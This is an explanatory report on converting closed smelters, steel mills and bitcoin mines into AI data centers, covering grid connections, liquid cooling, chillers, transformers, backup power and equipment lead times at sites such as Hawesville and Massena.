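# Equipment, permits and hiring when heavy-industry sites are converted to AI data centers

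## What changes when a smelter, steel mill or bitcoin mine is converted to AI computing?

Converting an industrial or bitcoin-mining site means rebuilding it to house AI servers, the computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Candidates include aluminum smelters, electric steel mills and bitcoin mines, where thousands of machines earn digital currency by repeating a calculation. Such sites can draw tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW) from the grid. A developer may wait years for a utility to provide a new connection of that size, but a closed smelter already has one.

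Very little else on the site suits AI servers. The developer has to add cooling, electrical equipment, network lines and staff, and apply for permits. Many of these steps leave a trace, meaning any public or observable sign of the conversion, such as a permit, a shipment record, a job advertisement or a machine visible from the air.

### Why developers want these sites

Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, ran from 1969 until 2022, when the company shut it and blamed energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Century expected the shutdown to last nine to twelve months, according to Ritenbaugh's *Alcoa courts data center industry as it puts closed, curtailed sites up for sale*. It never restarted the plant, and in February 2026 it sold the site to TeraWulf, a company that began in cryptocurrency mining and now develops data centers. The price was $200 million and a 6.8%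 stake, the cryptocurrency outlet ForkLog reports.

TeraWulf's federal filings list high-voltage transmission lines, an energized substation, a connection to the regional network and about 480 MW of available power among what it bought, according to Plautz's *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (2026). The list includes no equipment for cooling servers. The cash part of the price works out to roughly $420,000 per megawatt. Plautz's explanation for the sale is that aluminum makers earn little on each ton and need cheap, predictable power, while technology companies will sign expensive contracts. The number of possible sites is fairly large, since more than 30 US smelters have closed or gone idle in 45 years, by Ritenbaugh's count. Six remain, and only two of those ran at full capacity in 2025.

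Alcoa, the largest US aluminum producer, wants to make several such sales and has put ten closed or curtailed sites on the market as part of a plan to raise $500 million to $1 billion from asset sales. The company described these disposals as land sales in its *4Q25 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* in January 2026. Its chief executive, Bill Oplinger, later told a mining conference that the first would be complete by the end of June and that two more could follow quickly.

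Massena East was the furthest along, but its sale had still not gone through in mid-September. Alcoa closed this smelter, on the St. Lawrence River in northern New York, in 2014. On the April call recorded in Alcoa's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Presentation and Conference Call* (2026), Oplinger said that discussions about a data center project were advanced and that the developer had applied for public review. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site to Bitcoin Miner* (2026) reports that a day later he named the buyer as NYDIG, a bitcoin mining firm, and expected to complete the sale around the middle of the year.

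On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on new data centers able to draw 50 MW or more, the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to Scientific American. Two months later Alcoa was still only "very close" to selling, according to *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas-industry newsletter that opposes the moratorium and counts Massena among the projects it has frozen. Massena's town board, by contrast, voted 3–2 in September against a local six-month moratorium, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). Local rules were still unsettled in December, when residents could comment on a newly proposed law, according to North Country Now's *Town of Massena holding public hearing Thursday, Dec. 3 for proposed data center regulations*.

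It is also unclear whether Massena would be an AI site. North Country Colocation Services, which already mines bitcoin in the former smelter, plans a 1.5-million-square-foot, 635 MW facility. In October, North Country Now's *Massena resident says class action lawsuit next step* described the plan as an expansion by NYDIG. ForkLog reports that NYDIG, unlike many miners, remains committed to bitcoin. Alcoa calls the plan a "data center project", which could mean AI or bitcoin mining.

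Bitcoin mines attract developers for much the same reason as smelters. Mining companies own industrially zoned land and have plentiful cheap power, both of which AI developers lack (Smolaks, *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, 2025). AiOnX, a data center developer, is paying $500 million for a stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets so that it can convert Genesis's sites, according to *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026). Even a site chosen for its grid connection may need a bigger one. The Greenidge bitcoin mine in New York's Finger Lakes, now renamed Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, has requested another 200 MW from the grid, enough for roughly 150,000 homes (Misdary, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, 2026).

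### What stood there, and what stays

A smelter makes aluminum in potlines, long rows of electrolytic cells ("pots") wired in series. Direct current passes through each pot and separates the metal from aluminum oxide dissolved in molten salt. If the current stops, the contents freeze within hours, so smelters have high-capacity, reliable grid connections. The pots stand in very long halls, next to rectifiers that convert the grid's alternating current to direct current on too large a scale for a server hall to use without modification.

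Electric steel mills melt scrap with an arc that jumps from carbon electrodes to the metal. Their power demand surges and drops with every batch, and the furnace transformers are suited to little besides that load. The furnaces sit in tall bays under overhead cranes. In principle, a mill has the same attraction as a smelter, but all the sales and plans described above involve smelters and bitcoin mines, so we can only infer from how mills work what a developer would keep at one.

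A typical bitcoin mine is much flimsier. It consists of sheds or shipping containers full of small machines, with fans that pull outside air across them. Smolaks writes that many mines have no proper server racks, and that some machines stand outdoors with little more than a rain cover. Most mines have no spare cooling or power equipment and no backup power for a grid outage. Eisenband, writing as an engineering consultant in *Converting a bitcoin data center into an AI-focused data center* (2024), similarly finds that mines typically lack the building reliability, backup power and cooling that AI requires.

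| Type of site | Usually kept | Sometimes adapted | Replaced or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | Land, transmission lines, often the high-voltage substation | Potline halls, water supply | Pots and rectifiers go; server power distribution, liquid cooling, racks and network lines come in |
| Steel mill | Land, transmission lines, sometimes the substation | Crane bays, water treatment | Furnaces and furnace transformers go; the same additions as at a smelter |
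| Bitcoin mine | Land, transmission lines, usually the substation | Sheds, some of the site's own power distribution | Mining machines, shelving and fans go; liquid cooling, racks, larger network lines and at least some backup power come in |

### How to measure the electricity

Two quantities describe the size of a data center. IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment alone draw, in megawatts. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Their ratio at full capacity is the peak PUE:

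peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Operators normally publish power usage effectiveness (PUE) as an annual average, which makes a site look more efficient than the peak figure would. Cooling uses the most power on a few hot afternoons, and the grid connection has to cover those too. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) gives a PUE of 1.3 to 1.5 for efficient air-cooled facilities and about 1.1 to 1.2 for liquid-cooled ones that run on warm water.

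News stories often quote megawatts without specifying whether they mean facility power, which covers the whole site, or IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. At Hawesville, the 480 MW is facility power, so a peak PUE of 1.3 would leave about 370 MW for servers, and a peak PUE of 1.1 would leave about 435 MW. The 635 MW figure for Massena is less clear. New York Almanack compares it with the output of the nearby dam (it is roughly 70% as large), which suggests facility power. If it were IT power, a peak PUE of 1.3 would put the site's total draw above 820 MW.

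Equipment quantities can be estimated from a hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power and 130 MW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.3. The remaining 30 MW covers cooling and losses, which is generous for a liquid-cooled site in a cool climate but allows for refrigeration in hot weather and for equipment that still needs air cooling. The site would use a little over a quarter of Hawesville's available power and more than four times as much as the Massena mine did in its first year. A former worker there told a public meeting that the mine used 30 MW that year, all in one of six possible potlines, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public says no to data centers in Massena industrial zones* (2026).

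### Why AI racks need liquid cooling and steadier power

Servers stand in racks, which are steel cabinets about as tall as a door. Rack density is the power that one rack draws. Ordinary company data centers are built around 5 to 20 kilowatts (kW) per rack. Loizeau writes that a current rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws up to 142 kW and that the next generation should reach 220 kW. The hypothetical site would need 10,000 racks at 10 kW each. It would need about 700 if every rack drew 142 kW, or about 455 if every rack drew 220 kW.

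All the electricity a rack draws turns into heat. Cooling a 142 kW rack with air that warms by 15°C takes nearly eight cubic meters of air per second, and a hall has hundreds of racks. Water that warms by the same amount removes that heat at about 2.3 liters per second. This is why these racks use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips. A mining machine draws only a few kilowatts and can cool its chips by blowing air over them. A bitcoin mine's fans are therefore almost useless in an AI hall, even if the total power is the same.

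Interruptions also do more harm to AI training than to bitcoin mining. Mining machines work independently, so an outage costs the owner only the coins they would have earned during it. A training run spreads one calculation across thousands of chips that continually exchange results, so a fault in part of the hall can halt the whole job.

Operators disagree about how much backup AI computing justifies. Applied Digital, a mining company that turned to AI, designed its first AI building at Ellendale, North Dakota, with two utility feeds and two spare units for most groups of mechanical equipment. Smolaks adds that the design stores 360,000 gallons of chilled water so that cooling continues if the power fails. Loizeau describes less backup at neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips. A training job can restart from its last saved state after a failure and lose only seconds or minutes of work,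 so neoclouds tend to reserve batteries and generators for storage, networking and control systems. Where the grid is reliable, they often don't install enough diesel generators to carry the full load.

The two accounts fit different customers, and Loizeau expects some sites with few generators to need refitting as they take on work that users wait for. A long row of generators is therefore good evidence of a data center, but a short one does not rule out AI. The absence of liquid cooling is stronger evidence against AI, because liquid cooling is much harder to leave out.

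### What the buildings cost

Loizeau estimates that neoclouds build AI data centers for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud facilities. Denser racks shrink the building, which accounts for about 15% of the total. Warm-water cooling can remove most of the refrigeration machinery, and using less backup removes duplicate power equipment. Factory-made modules shorten construction from 24 months or more to around 12.

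This ratio compares AI with cloud computing, not with mining, so it can't be used to price the conversion of a mine into an AI hall. Still, an AI hall clearly costs more than a mine, because even the half-price design has liquid cooling, dense power distribution and protected storage, and a typical mine has none of them. Eisenband warns mine owners of "significant investment" but gives no figure. The $420,000 per megawatt at Hawesville is the price of a site with a grid connection and doesn't include any construction.

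### Reusing the building or starting again

A developer can put the new equipment inside the old structure or clear the ground and build. The Massena bitcoin mine moved into the old smelter, which was the cheaper option. A few hundred high-density racks need little floor space, but reuse is harder than that suggests because the racks are heavy and need pipework and clean air. Old industrial ground also complicates new construction, since contaminated soil is a reason to avoid digging foundations. Massena has three federal cleanup sites, mostly from aluminum production.

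The most demanding AI projects seem to favor new construction, partly because standard factory-made modules fit a cleared plot better than a potline hall. At Ellendale, for example, Applied Digital planned two new buildings, of 100 MW and 150 MW, for its AI tenant, CoreWeave, rather than refitting sheds. As of mid-2025, Applied Digital still had more than 100 MW of mining capacity, so a company's total power is a poor guide to how much of it serves AI.

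Whether the old building is cleared or kept affects what an outsider can find. Clearing a site requires demolition and building permits, and the earthworks and new roofs are visible in overhead images. If the old building stays, its roof may look the same for years, so the evidence has to come from electrical permits, deliveries and any outdoor cooling machinery. A change of use may also appear in one agency's files well before another's. In July 2026, the request for 200 MW at the Greenidge mine was already in the grid operator's public queue, but the state's environmental department told Misdary that it had received no new application about switching from mining to data center work.

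## What cooling equipment does the site need, and how much of it?

A former smelter, steel mill or bitcoin mine has no equipment that can collect heat at the chip, so the developer has to buy a new cooling system. Part of it goes inside the server hall, and the outdoor part can cover about as much ground as a soccer field for every 100 MW of servers.

### The path of the heat

A metal plate called a cold plate sits directly on top of the chip, and coolant flowing through narrow channels inside the plate carries the heat away. In the newest servers from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, the coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, an antifreeze. It can enter at 45°C and leave at about 55°C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

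The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, which pumps liquid through the racks and passes its heat to the building's water loop. Inside the unit, the coolant and the building's water run on opposite sides of thin metal walls, so heat passes between them but the liquids never mix. This keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the channels on the chips.

The building loop carries the heat outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks these sites, describes two common ways of releasing it. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves heat from the water into a refrigerant, then blows outside air over the refrigerant's coils. A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water and is usually paired with a separate chiller indoors. A dry cooler is simpler than either because it is a large radiator with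 fans and no refrigeration.

Before NVIDIA's current Rubin generation, cold plates covered only the main processors, and fans cooled the rest of the server. A hall with these older servers also needs air handlers, which blow the room's air across coils carrying cold water, transferring its heat to the same building loop. Rubin servers have no fans, but a hall may still contain other fan-cooled equipment.

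*Data Center Product and Offering Line Card* (2026), from the American manufacturer Trane, lists a small coolant distribution unit that handles up to 1.35 MW and larger ones that handle 2.5 to 14 MW. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need about 75 of the small units or eight of the largest, not counting spares. If 15 MW of the heat went into the air instead of the coolant, the site would also need about 17 of Trane's largest fan walls, which handle 900 kW each.

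### How much heat, and how much water to carry it

The hypothetical site has 130 MW of facility power, including 100 MW of IT power. Its building loop has to carry more than 100 MW of heat, because batteries, pumps and lights also warm the building, but less than 130 MW, because the electricity that drives outdoor compressors and fans turns into heat outside. As a rule of thumb, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, attributes 60–80% of non-IT electricity to cooling and 15–30% to the electrical system. Here that would be 18–24 MW for cooling and 4.5–9 MW for electrical losses. A heat load of 120 MW is therefore a cautious estimate, probably several megawatts too high.

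The flow of water follows from a standard formula:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For water it is about 4.18 kilojoules. If the water warms by 10°C on its way through the building, then:

flow = 120,000 kW ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 2,900 kg per second

The required flow is 2.9 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 15 minutes. Adding antifreeze raises it by a few percent, since glycol holds less heat than water. Letting the water warm by 15°C instead of 10°C cuts the flow by a third.

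The site circulates this water rather than consuming it. Earls and Kreps (2025), in *Independent Assessment of the Proposed Cayuga Data Campus*, examined TeraWulf's plan to replace a retired coal power plant in Lansing, New York, with a data center. The 138 MW first phase would need one fill of about 300,000 gallons and small top-ups afterwards. At the same ratio, a 100 MW site would hold about 217,000 gallons, and its pumps would circulate all of it roughly every five minutes. Developers need the flow rate to size the pipes and pumps, but it is of little use for estimating the water bill.

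### How many chillers, and how large a yard

Assuming each air-cooled chiller removes 1.5 MW of heat, removing 120 MW requires 80 chillers. Adding one spare for every five would bring the total to 96.

A current data sheet from Trane (2026) suggests that 1.5 MW is realistic but rather small. The company's air-cooled models for data centers run from about 1 to 3 MW. A 1.5 MW machine falls near the bottom of the middle size, which covers 1.4 to 2.1 MW. The middle-size model is 15.8 meters long and 2.2 meters wide, weighs 18 metric tons and has 24 fans on top. Eighty of them would cover about 2,800 square meters and weigh more than 1,400 metric tons.

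The yard has to be larger than the combined area of the chillers, because each one draws in air from the sides and technicians need room to reach it. If the gaps bring the total to two or three times that area, the yard would cover 5,700 to 8,500 square meters, or about 1.4 to 2.1 acres. A soccer field is in the middle of that range.

The yard can be smaller if the site uses larger chillers. Trane's biggest model would reduce the number needed to about 40. YORK's *YDAM Air-cooled Magnetic Bearing Centrifugal Chiller* advertises 3.5 MW of cooling in 450 square feet, although the capacity range on the same page stops at 3.35 MW. At the lower figure, the site would need 36 machines, and the machines themselves would cover only about 1,500 square meters.

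Real sites have similar numbers of chillers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, counts 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025 and estimates that they could support 200 MW. That is about 1.65 MW each, so the hypothetical site would need 73. Epoch AI calculates capacity from the machines' visible features rather than measuring it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, operating conditions can make a chiller's true capacity differ from such an estimate by up to a factor of two, though errors in practice have been much smaller.

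The eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are each almost exactly the size of the hypothetical building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each at 103 MW of IT power. The chillers beside them have 24 fans each, the same number as Trane's middle model.

Chillers can go on the roof. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario where TeraWulf also mined bitcoin, the company is putting up a new AI building with more than 160 MW of IT capacity. Its frame uses 5,600 tons of steel, some of it in a rooftop structure for dozens of cooling units, according to *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*. The roof of an old potline hall wasn't designed for such a load, so a developer who keeps the hall will probably have to put the cooling beside it.

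### Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers compared

The choice between the outdoor machines is mostly a trade of water against electricity and space.

| For 120 MW of heat | Air-cooled chillers | Dry coolers | Cooling towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water use after filling | Almost none | Almost none, unless they spray mist on hot days | About 260 million gallons a year |
| Electricity use | Highest, mainly for compressors | Much lower than chillers, but more fan power than towers | Lowest if the towers run alone, more if indoor chillers run too |
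| Outdoor machines | About 80 at 1.5 MW, or 40 at 3 MW | Varies with the weather and the water temperature | About four very large ones |

The water figure for conventional cooling towers, 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, comes from NVIDIA. NVIDIA has an interest in making towers look wasteful because it is promoting servers that can run without them, but the figure is physically plausible. Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation alone for a full year would take about 3.4 million gallons, and few sites run at full load all year.

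Cooling towers need far less ground than chillers. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. It estimated that the seven remove about 210 MW of heat, which almost exactly matches the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document. Four such towers could handle the hypothetical site. If the building also needed refrigeration, six indoor water-cooled chillers of the largest size Trane makes, 21 MW, would be enough.

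Dry coolers use much less electricity than chillers because they have no compressors. Their fans use more than those of cooling towers, since blowing air over a coil removes heat less efficiently than evaporation does. Dry coolers can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air. On a 30°C afternoon, a dry cooler removes heat easily from water at 50°C, slowly from water at 35°C and not at all from water at 25°C. The smaller the difference between the water and air temperatures, the more coils and fans the site needs. On hot days, some operators cool the incoming air by spraying a fine mist into it, which is called adiabatic cooling. SemiAnalysis reports that adiabatic cooling uses less water than full evaporative cooling and that Colossus 2 has both dry and adiabatic units.

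Large new AI projects mostly avoid evaporative cooling. Epoch AI reports that at least six of the seven US Stargate sites will use closed loops that do not evaporate water, in response to public concern about water use. However, the cooling equipment first installed at a site may not be what it ends up using. By February 2026, the operator of Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had disconnected or removed every air-cooled chiller and relied on evaporative cooling towers alone, according to Epoch AI.

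### Why the old water system rarely fits

The water systems at smelters and steel mills often supply the wrong amount of water for cooling servers. A smelter's pots lose most of their heat to the air, and the plant uses water mainly for casting metal and cooling auxiliary equipment. TeraWulf's energy plan for Hawesville, which the company submitted to Kentucky in August 2026, puts the old smelter's consumption at 550,000 gallons a day. By NVIDIA's figure, that would supply cooling towers for only 77 MW of servers, about a fifth of what the new data center will have.

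A coal plant's water supply can be more than large enough to cool a data center and still be poorly suited to it. The plant at Lansing drew up to 245 million gallons a day from Cayuga Lake, nearly four times the flow in the 100 MW example. But lake water carries silt and living organisms that foul heat exchangers, and returning it warm can harm aquatic life, so the Clean Water Act regulates such discharges in the United States. The planned data center would take no cooling water from the lake.

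Cooling systems at electric steel mills are also difficult to reuse. The mills pump water through the furnace walls and spray it onto hot steel, where it picks up oil and flakes of metal oxide. Their treatment plants remove these contaminants, and their pipes run to the furnace and the casting machine. A server hall needs clean water in a sealed loop, with pipes routed to different places.

Most of the equipment that remains useful is at the edge of the system. A developer might keep the intake, storage tanks for firefighting, or enough of the treatment plant to fill the new loop. River water could also cool the loop through a heat exchanger, if regulators allowed the warm discharge.

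TeraWulf's plan for Hawesville describes a closed loop with outdoor air coolers, no evaporative towers and no water from the Ohio River. Kentucky has nonetheless authorized the withdrawal or transfer of water there, in a volume no greater than the smelter's. Lake Mariner still has its old lake intake, which TeraWulf says it does not use for cooling. A water permit or an intake pipe is therefore weak evidence of how a site cools its servers.

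Bitcoin mines usually cool their machines with air and have no comparable water system to take over. A mining building can still hold denser servers if the developer brings water to the racks. One 2 MW building at Lake Mariner began as a test of cryptocurrency mining and now holds such servers. It uses rear-door heat exchangers, which are water-cooled radiators in the back of each rack that cool the air as it leaves. This avoids fitting plates to every chip, but TeraWulf uses direct-to-chip liquid cooling in its newest buildings for the AI cloud company Fluidstack.

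### Denser racks and warmer coolant

Racks may come to draw far more than the 220 kW that Loizeau expects of the next generation. In June 2025 Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, was already talking about 600 kW racks, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*.

At 600 kW per rack, 100 MW of servers would fit in fewer than 170 racks. Each rack would need about 14 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C, so the pipes inside the hall would have to be much wider. The outdoor equipment has to release the same 120 MW of heat whether it comes from 170 racks or 10,000.

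Coolant temperature affects which cooling equipment the site needs in its yard. If the liquid can enter the servers at 45°C, a dry cooler can cool it in weather that would previously have required a chiller. Suppose the coolant distribution unit and the dry cooler each need a temperature difference of about 5°C to transfer heat. The system could then run without refrigeration until the outside air reached 35°C, which seldom happens in northern New York but sometimes does in Kentucky.

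Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin system needs no chillers because it accepts water at 45°C, even though it draws twice as much power as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. Ali Heydari, the company's director of data center cooling, is a little more cautious and says some climates might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year".

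A site that needs refrigeration for only 1% of the year, or about 88 afternoon hours, still has to own or rent chillers. It may need fewer of them, because the dry coolers will have removed most of the heat and the chillers only have to cool the water by the last few degrees. Joe Capes, who runs the cooling manufacturer LiquidStack, told Facilities Dive that chillers could still have a role in halls that contain only Vera Rubin servers. The case for chillers is stronger in halls with earlier servers, because part of that equipment depends on cool air.

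Manufacturers seem to be preparing for both outcomes. Trane's data sheet for its large air-cooled chiller lists water temperatures of 16 to 29°C, well below the maximum Rubin can accept. FacilitiesNet's *York* (2026) reports that YORK's new machine supports warmer water for cooling AI chips.

Colossus 2 used air-cooled chillers for its first servers and later added dry coolers. By January 2026 the operator had nearly finished a large array of dry coolers beside the building, and by April that array was running and a second was half complete. More chillers also arrived over the same months, so the dry coolers were not replacing them.

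This makes chillers a weaker sign of a conversion than they were a few years ago. Large numbers of them still point to a large cooling load, but their absence is now only weak evidence against AI use if the site has other equipment to release the heat. Dry coolers for 120 MW are easy to see.

### What stands indoors and what stands outdoors

Cold plates, coolant distribution units, air handlers, water-cooled chillers and most of the pumps are indoors. Air-cooled chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers have to stand in the open or on the roof because they need a lot of outside air.

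The cooling equipment most specific to AI is the megawatt-range coolant distribution unit, which is used mainly for AI and scientific supercomputing. Chillers are less specific because hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers all buy them. An image of the roof will not show coolant distribution units, so evidence of them has to come from a purchase announcement, a shipping record or a mechanical plan.

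Outdoor machines are better evidence of size. They can also help estimate the ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE), which depends heavily on the cooling design. TeraWulf's August plan gives Hawesville about 370 MW of computing capacity within a 482 MW connection, a peak PUE of 1.3. The company's website lists 401 MW of IT capacity within 480 MW, or about 1.2. The change might reflect more efficient cooling or only a different way of counting. A clear image of the finished yard could help show which, because a site full of chillers would have trouble meeting the lower figure on a hot day.

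### How long the equipment takes to arrive

Buyers worldwide wait about 20 to 43 weeks for chillers, room air handlers and cooling towers, according to *Supply chain*, a 2026 market review by the construction consultancy Linesight. In the United States and Canada, most mechanical equipment takes 26 to 40 weeks. Factory-assembled cooling modules take about 38 weeks, up from 32 in 2024, because they require more skilled factory labor. Linesight describes this market as tight but stable and expects chillers and towers to cost 10–12% more in late 2026 than at the start of 2024.

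The evidence on coolant distribution units is older and less reliable. In 2025 Capes said demand was four to five times supply and some competitors needed a year to deliver, according to Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*. Capes was describing rivals' delivery times, and manufacturers have since had time to expand. A wait of six months to a year seems a reasonable guess for late 2026, but a developer would want a written quotation.

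These waits are short enough to overlap with demolition. TeraWulf bought the Hawesville site in February 2026 and plans to open it in phases from 2027. If chillers had a 40-week lead time and were ordered that March, they would have arrived in December, while much of the site was probably still under construction. Rented equipment can also cover a shortfall. In its projection for Colossus 2, Epoch AI assumes mobile coolers may supply part of the final capacity.

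## What electrical equipment must be ordered, and how long does it take to arrive?

The power line at an old smelter or mill carries electricity at a voltage hundreds of times too high for a server hall. Transformers, switches and batteries must lower the voltage and keep the supply steady. A converted site can often keep the large transformers where the line comes in. The developer has to buy most of the rest, and the slowest items take about two years to arrive, roughly as long as it takes to build a conventional data center.

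### From the transmission line to the rack

Transmission lines use high voltage because the same power then needs less current, and current heats the wires. At 138 kilovolts (kV), a common American transmission voltage, the hypothetical site's 130 MW of facility power requires less than 600 amps. At 480 volts, the usual level inside American data centers, it would require about 165,000 amps. The site therefore lowers the voltage in stages and keeps the low-voltage cables short.

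The first stage is the power transformer, a large oil-filled machine in the substation that lowers the line's voltage to medium voltage, typically between 10 and 35 kV. Medium-voltage switchgear comes next. Its breakers and switches split the supply into separate feeders and disconnect any feeder that develops a fault, so a damaged cable cuts power to only part of the site. Building transformers beside the halls then lower each feeder's voltage to 480 volts. A building transformer rated at 2.5 megavolt-amperes (MVA) delivers about 3,000 amps.

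*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual path from there. The power first passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of batteries and the electronics that charge and discharge them. In the common "online" type, the servers' power always flows through those electronics, so the batteries can take over without a gap. Distribution units then divide the supply among the racks. Inside each rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current at about 48 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage to around one volt.

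Every stage loses some power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's own distribution and 2–4% in the UPS. For 100 MW of servers, that is roughly 4 to 7 MW, which fits the lower part of the 4.5–9 MW range from SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb for electrical losses. Another 4–6% is lost in the racks' power supplies and 8–12% on the circuit boards. These later losses count as IT power, so of the 100 MW that enters the racks, at most 83 to 88 MW reaches the chips.

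The 48-volt stage is becoming impractical because high-power racks need so much current. A 220 kW rack already needs about 4,600 amps at that voltage, and a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026). Designers are therefore moving to 800-volt direct current, at which a 1 MW rack would need 1,250 amps. At first, a separate cabinet beside the servers can convert the 480-volt supply to 800 volts. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) describes later equipment that would convert medium-voltage alternating current directly to 800-volt direct current, eliminating the 480-volt stage.

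Solid-state transformers, which replace much of a conventional transformer's steel and copper with fast electronic switches, could do this. Lee and colleagues write that they must become more reliable before they can fully replace conventional transformers. A conversion ordered in 2026 will probably still have rows of conventional building transformers, but a site built a few years later might have far fewer for the same computing power.

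### How many transformers the 100 MW site needs

A transformer has to be somewhat larger than the site's megawatts suggest. In an alternating-current system, part of the current only sloshes back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing useful work, but it still heats the transformer. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to the total that the transformer has to carry. At a power factor of 0.95:

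total load = 130 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 137 MVA

Two 75 MVA power transformers would cover this with a little to spare. If one failed, the other could supply only about 71 MW, too little to run all the servers even with the cooling off. A third transformer of the same size would leave two working after a failure, an arrangement engineers call N+1 (the number needed plus one).

Supplying 137 MVA takes a minimum of about 55 building transformers of 2.5 MVA each, with every unit fully loaded and no spares. Some operators build two electrical paths, each able to carry the whole load, which doubles the count to 110. If the servers get a second path but the cooling does not, the count is about 100. A cheaper method is to split the load among four paths, each running at three quarters of its capacity, so that any three can carry everything if the fourth fails. This takes about 74 transformers.

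Each added power path also needs its own switchgear and cabling, and usually its own UPS. The amount of equipment therefore depends almost as much on how much outage risk the operator will accept as on the size of the site. A purchase of 110 building transformers could be for either 100 MW of servers with full duplication or 200 MW with none.

### What the old plant can supply

A smelter's rectifiers are less useful to a data center than their voltage and power suggest. Each pot needs only four or five volts but a very large current, and because the pots are wired in series, their voltages add up. A line of 200 pots at 4.5 volts each needs 900 volts, and at 150,000 amps it draws 135 MW. Both the voltage and the power are close to what the hypothetical site would need if it used the new 800-volt designs.

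A developer would do better to start with new equipment than to adapt a potline's rectifier station for a server hall, because so much of the station would need replacing. A potline is a single circuit, and its rectifiers hold the current steady while the voltage varies with the condition of the pots. A server hall needs a steady voltage for hundreds of racks in parallel, each drawing a different and changing current. It also needs breakers that can isolate one faulty rack without stopping its neighbors.

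The transformers upstream of the rectifiers are more likely to be reusable. At some smelters, the incoming transformers step the line down to an ordinary medium voltage that supplies both the rectifiers and the rest of the plant. New switchgear can connect at the same point. At others, the rectifiers' own transformers take power directly from the high-voltage line. Removing them leaves the site with a grid connection but no supply at a usable voltage, so the developer has to order power transformers.

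Even suitable transformers can stay only if they are in good condition and can supply the site with one of them out of service. Heat and moisture slowly destroy the paper insulation around the coils, so engineers check for damage by analyzing the gases dissolved in the oil. An energized substation like the one at Hawesville is therefore worth more than one that has been switched off for ten years. The developer also has to find out who owns the transformers, because at some plants they belong to the utility.

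Steel mills also have electrical equipment that a data center may be able to reuse. The furnace transformer has no use there, because it is designed to turn medium voltage into a few hundred to somewhat over a thousand volts at tens of thousands of amps, and to survive repeated short circuits as scrap falls against the electrodes. The main transformers upstream may be reusable, although years of surges could have aged them. Many mills also have equipment that steadies the grid's voltage when the furnace's arc flickers. It might help with the uneven load of AI training, but it stores almost no energy, so it can't make up for a shortage of grid power.

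Bitcoin mines need the least new equipment to bring power from the grid to the building. A working mine already has a substation, medium-voltage cables and building transformers, some of which may supply a voltage that a server hall can use. But it lacks protection against power interruptions. Between January 2023 and September 2025, the Texas grid operator ERCOT recorded 26 disturbances in which more than 100 MW of load at cryptocurrency sites dropped off the grid, according to Mughees and colleagues. The affected load fell by 17% to 95%. An AI hall needs a steadier supply, so the developer has to add UPS units and perhaps generators and a second electrical path.

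### What the generators and batteries do

When the grid fails, the UPS batteries take over at once. Running 100 MW of servers on batteries for five minutes requires about 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) of storage. The diesel generators start within seconds, and automatic switches connect them once their output is steady. The generators can run as long as the operator can deliver fuel.

Covering all 130 MW with 2.8 MW generators would take 47 machines, not counting spares. Some AI sites have far fewer for their size. In *Buried in Stargate's Permits*, Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues found 62 emergency generators with a combined capacity of about 170 MW in a January 2026 air permit for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that the eight buildings there have about 824 MW of IT power, so the generators cover about a fifth of it. Covering the same share of IT power at the hypothetical site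 would take eight machines. Further permits could add to the generator capacity at Abilene.

Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Koppelman and colleagues that this was a modest amount of backup, since a site normally has about enough generation to power its IT equipment. Chien offered two explanations, which are hard to tell apart from outside: the operator might accept an occasional outage, or it might have been unable to get more generators.

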